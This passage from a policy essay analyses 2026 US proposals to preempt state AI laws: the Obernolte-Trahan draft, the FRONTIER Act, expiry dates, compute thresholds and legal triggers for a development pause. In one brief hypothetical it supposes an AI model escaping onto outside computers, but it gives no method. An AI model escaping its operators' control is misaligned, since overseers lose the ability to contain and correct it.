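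In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year ban on states regulating how companies build AI models. In return, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish safety plans and let licensed auditors inspect them every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Two technology trade groups supported the draft. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption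 of state law would make it do more harm than good.

Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. After Democrats won both houses, Trahan published an outline of a new version on November 19. It uses "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In early December no federal statute overrode state AI laws, and the question will pass to the new Congress in January.

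Trahan broke no promise, because Congress had enacted nothing. But a company that saw the June draft as a settlement would have learned how quickly an election can change the terms. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, had argued in *The Night Before Preemption* that people who want fast AI development are running out of time, while safety advocates think time is on their side. The Democrats who refused the June draft have been proved right so far, at least about the terms on offer. Refusing to bargain is therefore risky for opponents of regulation too. In the formula, they must compare the proposed law with what would happen without it, which may be a harsher law two years later.

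### Expiry dates and fixed thresholds

An expiry date keeps a law from becoming permanent through inertia. Under the June draft, the audits and disclosure duties would have lapsed after three years, along with the broadest limits on states, unless Congress renewed them. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that only the limit on state laws would expire under his draft bill, and the rest would be permanent. A company worried about escalation would get temporary protection from state laws in return for permanent federal duties, although those duties are mild.

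An expiry date guarantees another vote, in a political mood nobody can predict. If the law expires a month after a serious accident, Congress will feel obliged to pass something, and supporters of licensing can attach it to the renewal. If AI seems harmless that year, the audits may lapse just as the models become dangerous. Renewal can also become routine, and then nobody will be reassured by the expiry date. Fiefia worried instead that the three-year limit on states was too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel that Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. If Kokotajlo is right that AI will probably automate AI research in 2027, a freeze that began that year would prevent states from acting during the whole period Kokotajlo fears most.

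Congress could also write a law's thresholds into the statute and let nobody else tighten them. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. If Congress alone could lower that number, a regulator couldn't gradually extend the law to small companies. The department in the Sanders and Casar bill could do that, because it could adjust the bill's threshold every year.

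Technology will change which models a fixed threshold covers, even if the law stays the same. Belrose's estimate of falling hardware costs implies that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost a quarter as much in five years, so more companies would cross the threshold without any vote. Better algorithms would let capable models fall below it. Carlsmith cites an estimate under which a model as capable as one at the threshold would need only an eighth as much computing power after two years, or about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the law wouldn't cover it. The first dangerous model below the threshold would give advocates an honest reason to ask for a lower one, and opponents would call the request the escalation they had predicted. A fixed threshold restrains officials, but advocates can still ask Congress for a new law. They would have to do so publicly, which would give opponents a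 chance to fight the request.

### Trading preemption for federal rules

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argues that people who want fast AI development and people who worry about safety should make a deal, because both understand the technology and both risk losing influence within their own coalitions. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would accept narrow preemption of state laws if the federal framework is strong. Such a trade could give companies something that outweighs the added chance of a pause.

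The first weakness of trading preemption for audits is that one may outlast the other. A future Congress could repeal the preemption and keep the audits, leaving companies with both federal and state rules. Advocates' more immediate fear is that an administration that disliked the audits could leave the agency short of staff while states remained unable to act. The June draft makes both provisions expire on the same day, but that doesn't prevent this, because an agency can stop doing its job long before the law lapses. A better link would suspend the preemption whenever the required audits stopped, but somebody would have to certify that they had stopped, and the companies would challenge that finding in court.

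Courts could also read the preemption more broadly than its drafters intended. Fiefia and 202 other state legislators warned in June that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Some proposed exchanges have also offered one side very little. The White House framework of March would have overridden the most important state laws and replaced them with "essentially nothing", according to *The Federal AI Policy Framework*. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, made the reverse complaint, that a bargain would trade new online safety rules for narrow and undefined preemption.

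A federal floor may fail as a bargain because it gives companies so little. They would still face different rules in every state that went further, and courts or officials would have to decide which state laws were more protective. But a floor could attract some Republicans. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming argued in Semafor's *Debatable* for a national standard that lets states go further.

Even complete federal preemption of state AI laws would offer limited protection to anyone who mainly fears a global pause. It would stop states from building on each other's laws, as Illinois did with California's. But a global pause would have to come from the US and other national governments, and a federal audit agency would put the expertise needed for one closer to the officials who could order it.

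### Conditions for starting and ending a pause

A law could also state the condition under which the government may halt AI development, who must confirm that the condition has been met, and when the halt ends. Opponents could then negotiate over those terms instead of imagining the worst. If a halt lapsed after six months unless both houses voted to extend it, it would be less likely to become indefinite by default, which was Barnett's main worry about temporary pauses.

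But writing a trigger for a pause into law can make a pause more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model escapes onto outside computers in the next few years, and that half of such escapes would lead to a pause even without a law requiring one. A law requiring a pause after any escape would raise the chance of a pause by ten percentage points, ten times the increase that the opponent in the example could accept. Advocates might reasonably prefer such a law to a vague promise, but it would be harder to pass than one that didn't mention a pause.

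The end condition is likely to cause more trouble than the trigger. Opponents will expect a pause to last forever if its end condition is as strict as PauseAI's. If the pause ends automatically after six months, training may resume before the original fault is fixed, and advocates will ask for an extension. A neutral panel could decide when to end the pause, but both sides would fight over who sat on it.

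Conditions in one law also can't limit the government's powers under another, such as the export controls it used against Claude Fable. A company that accepted a limited emergency power in return for predictability would have to ask Congress to narrow those export powers in the same bill.
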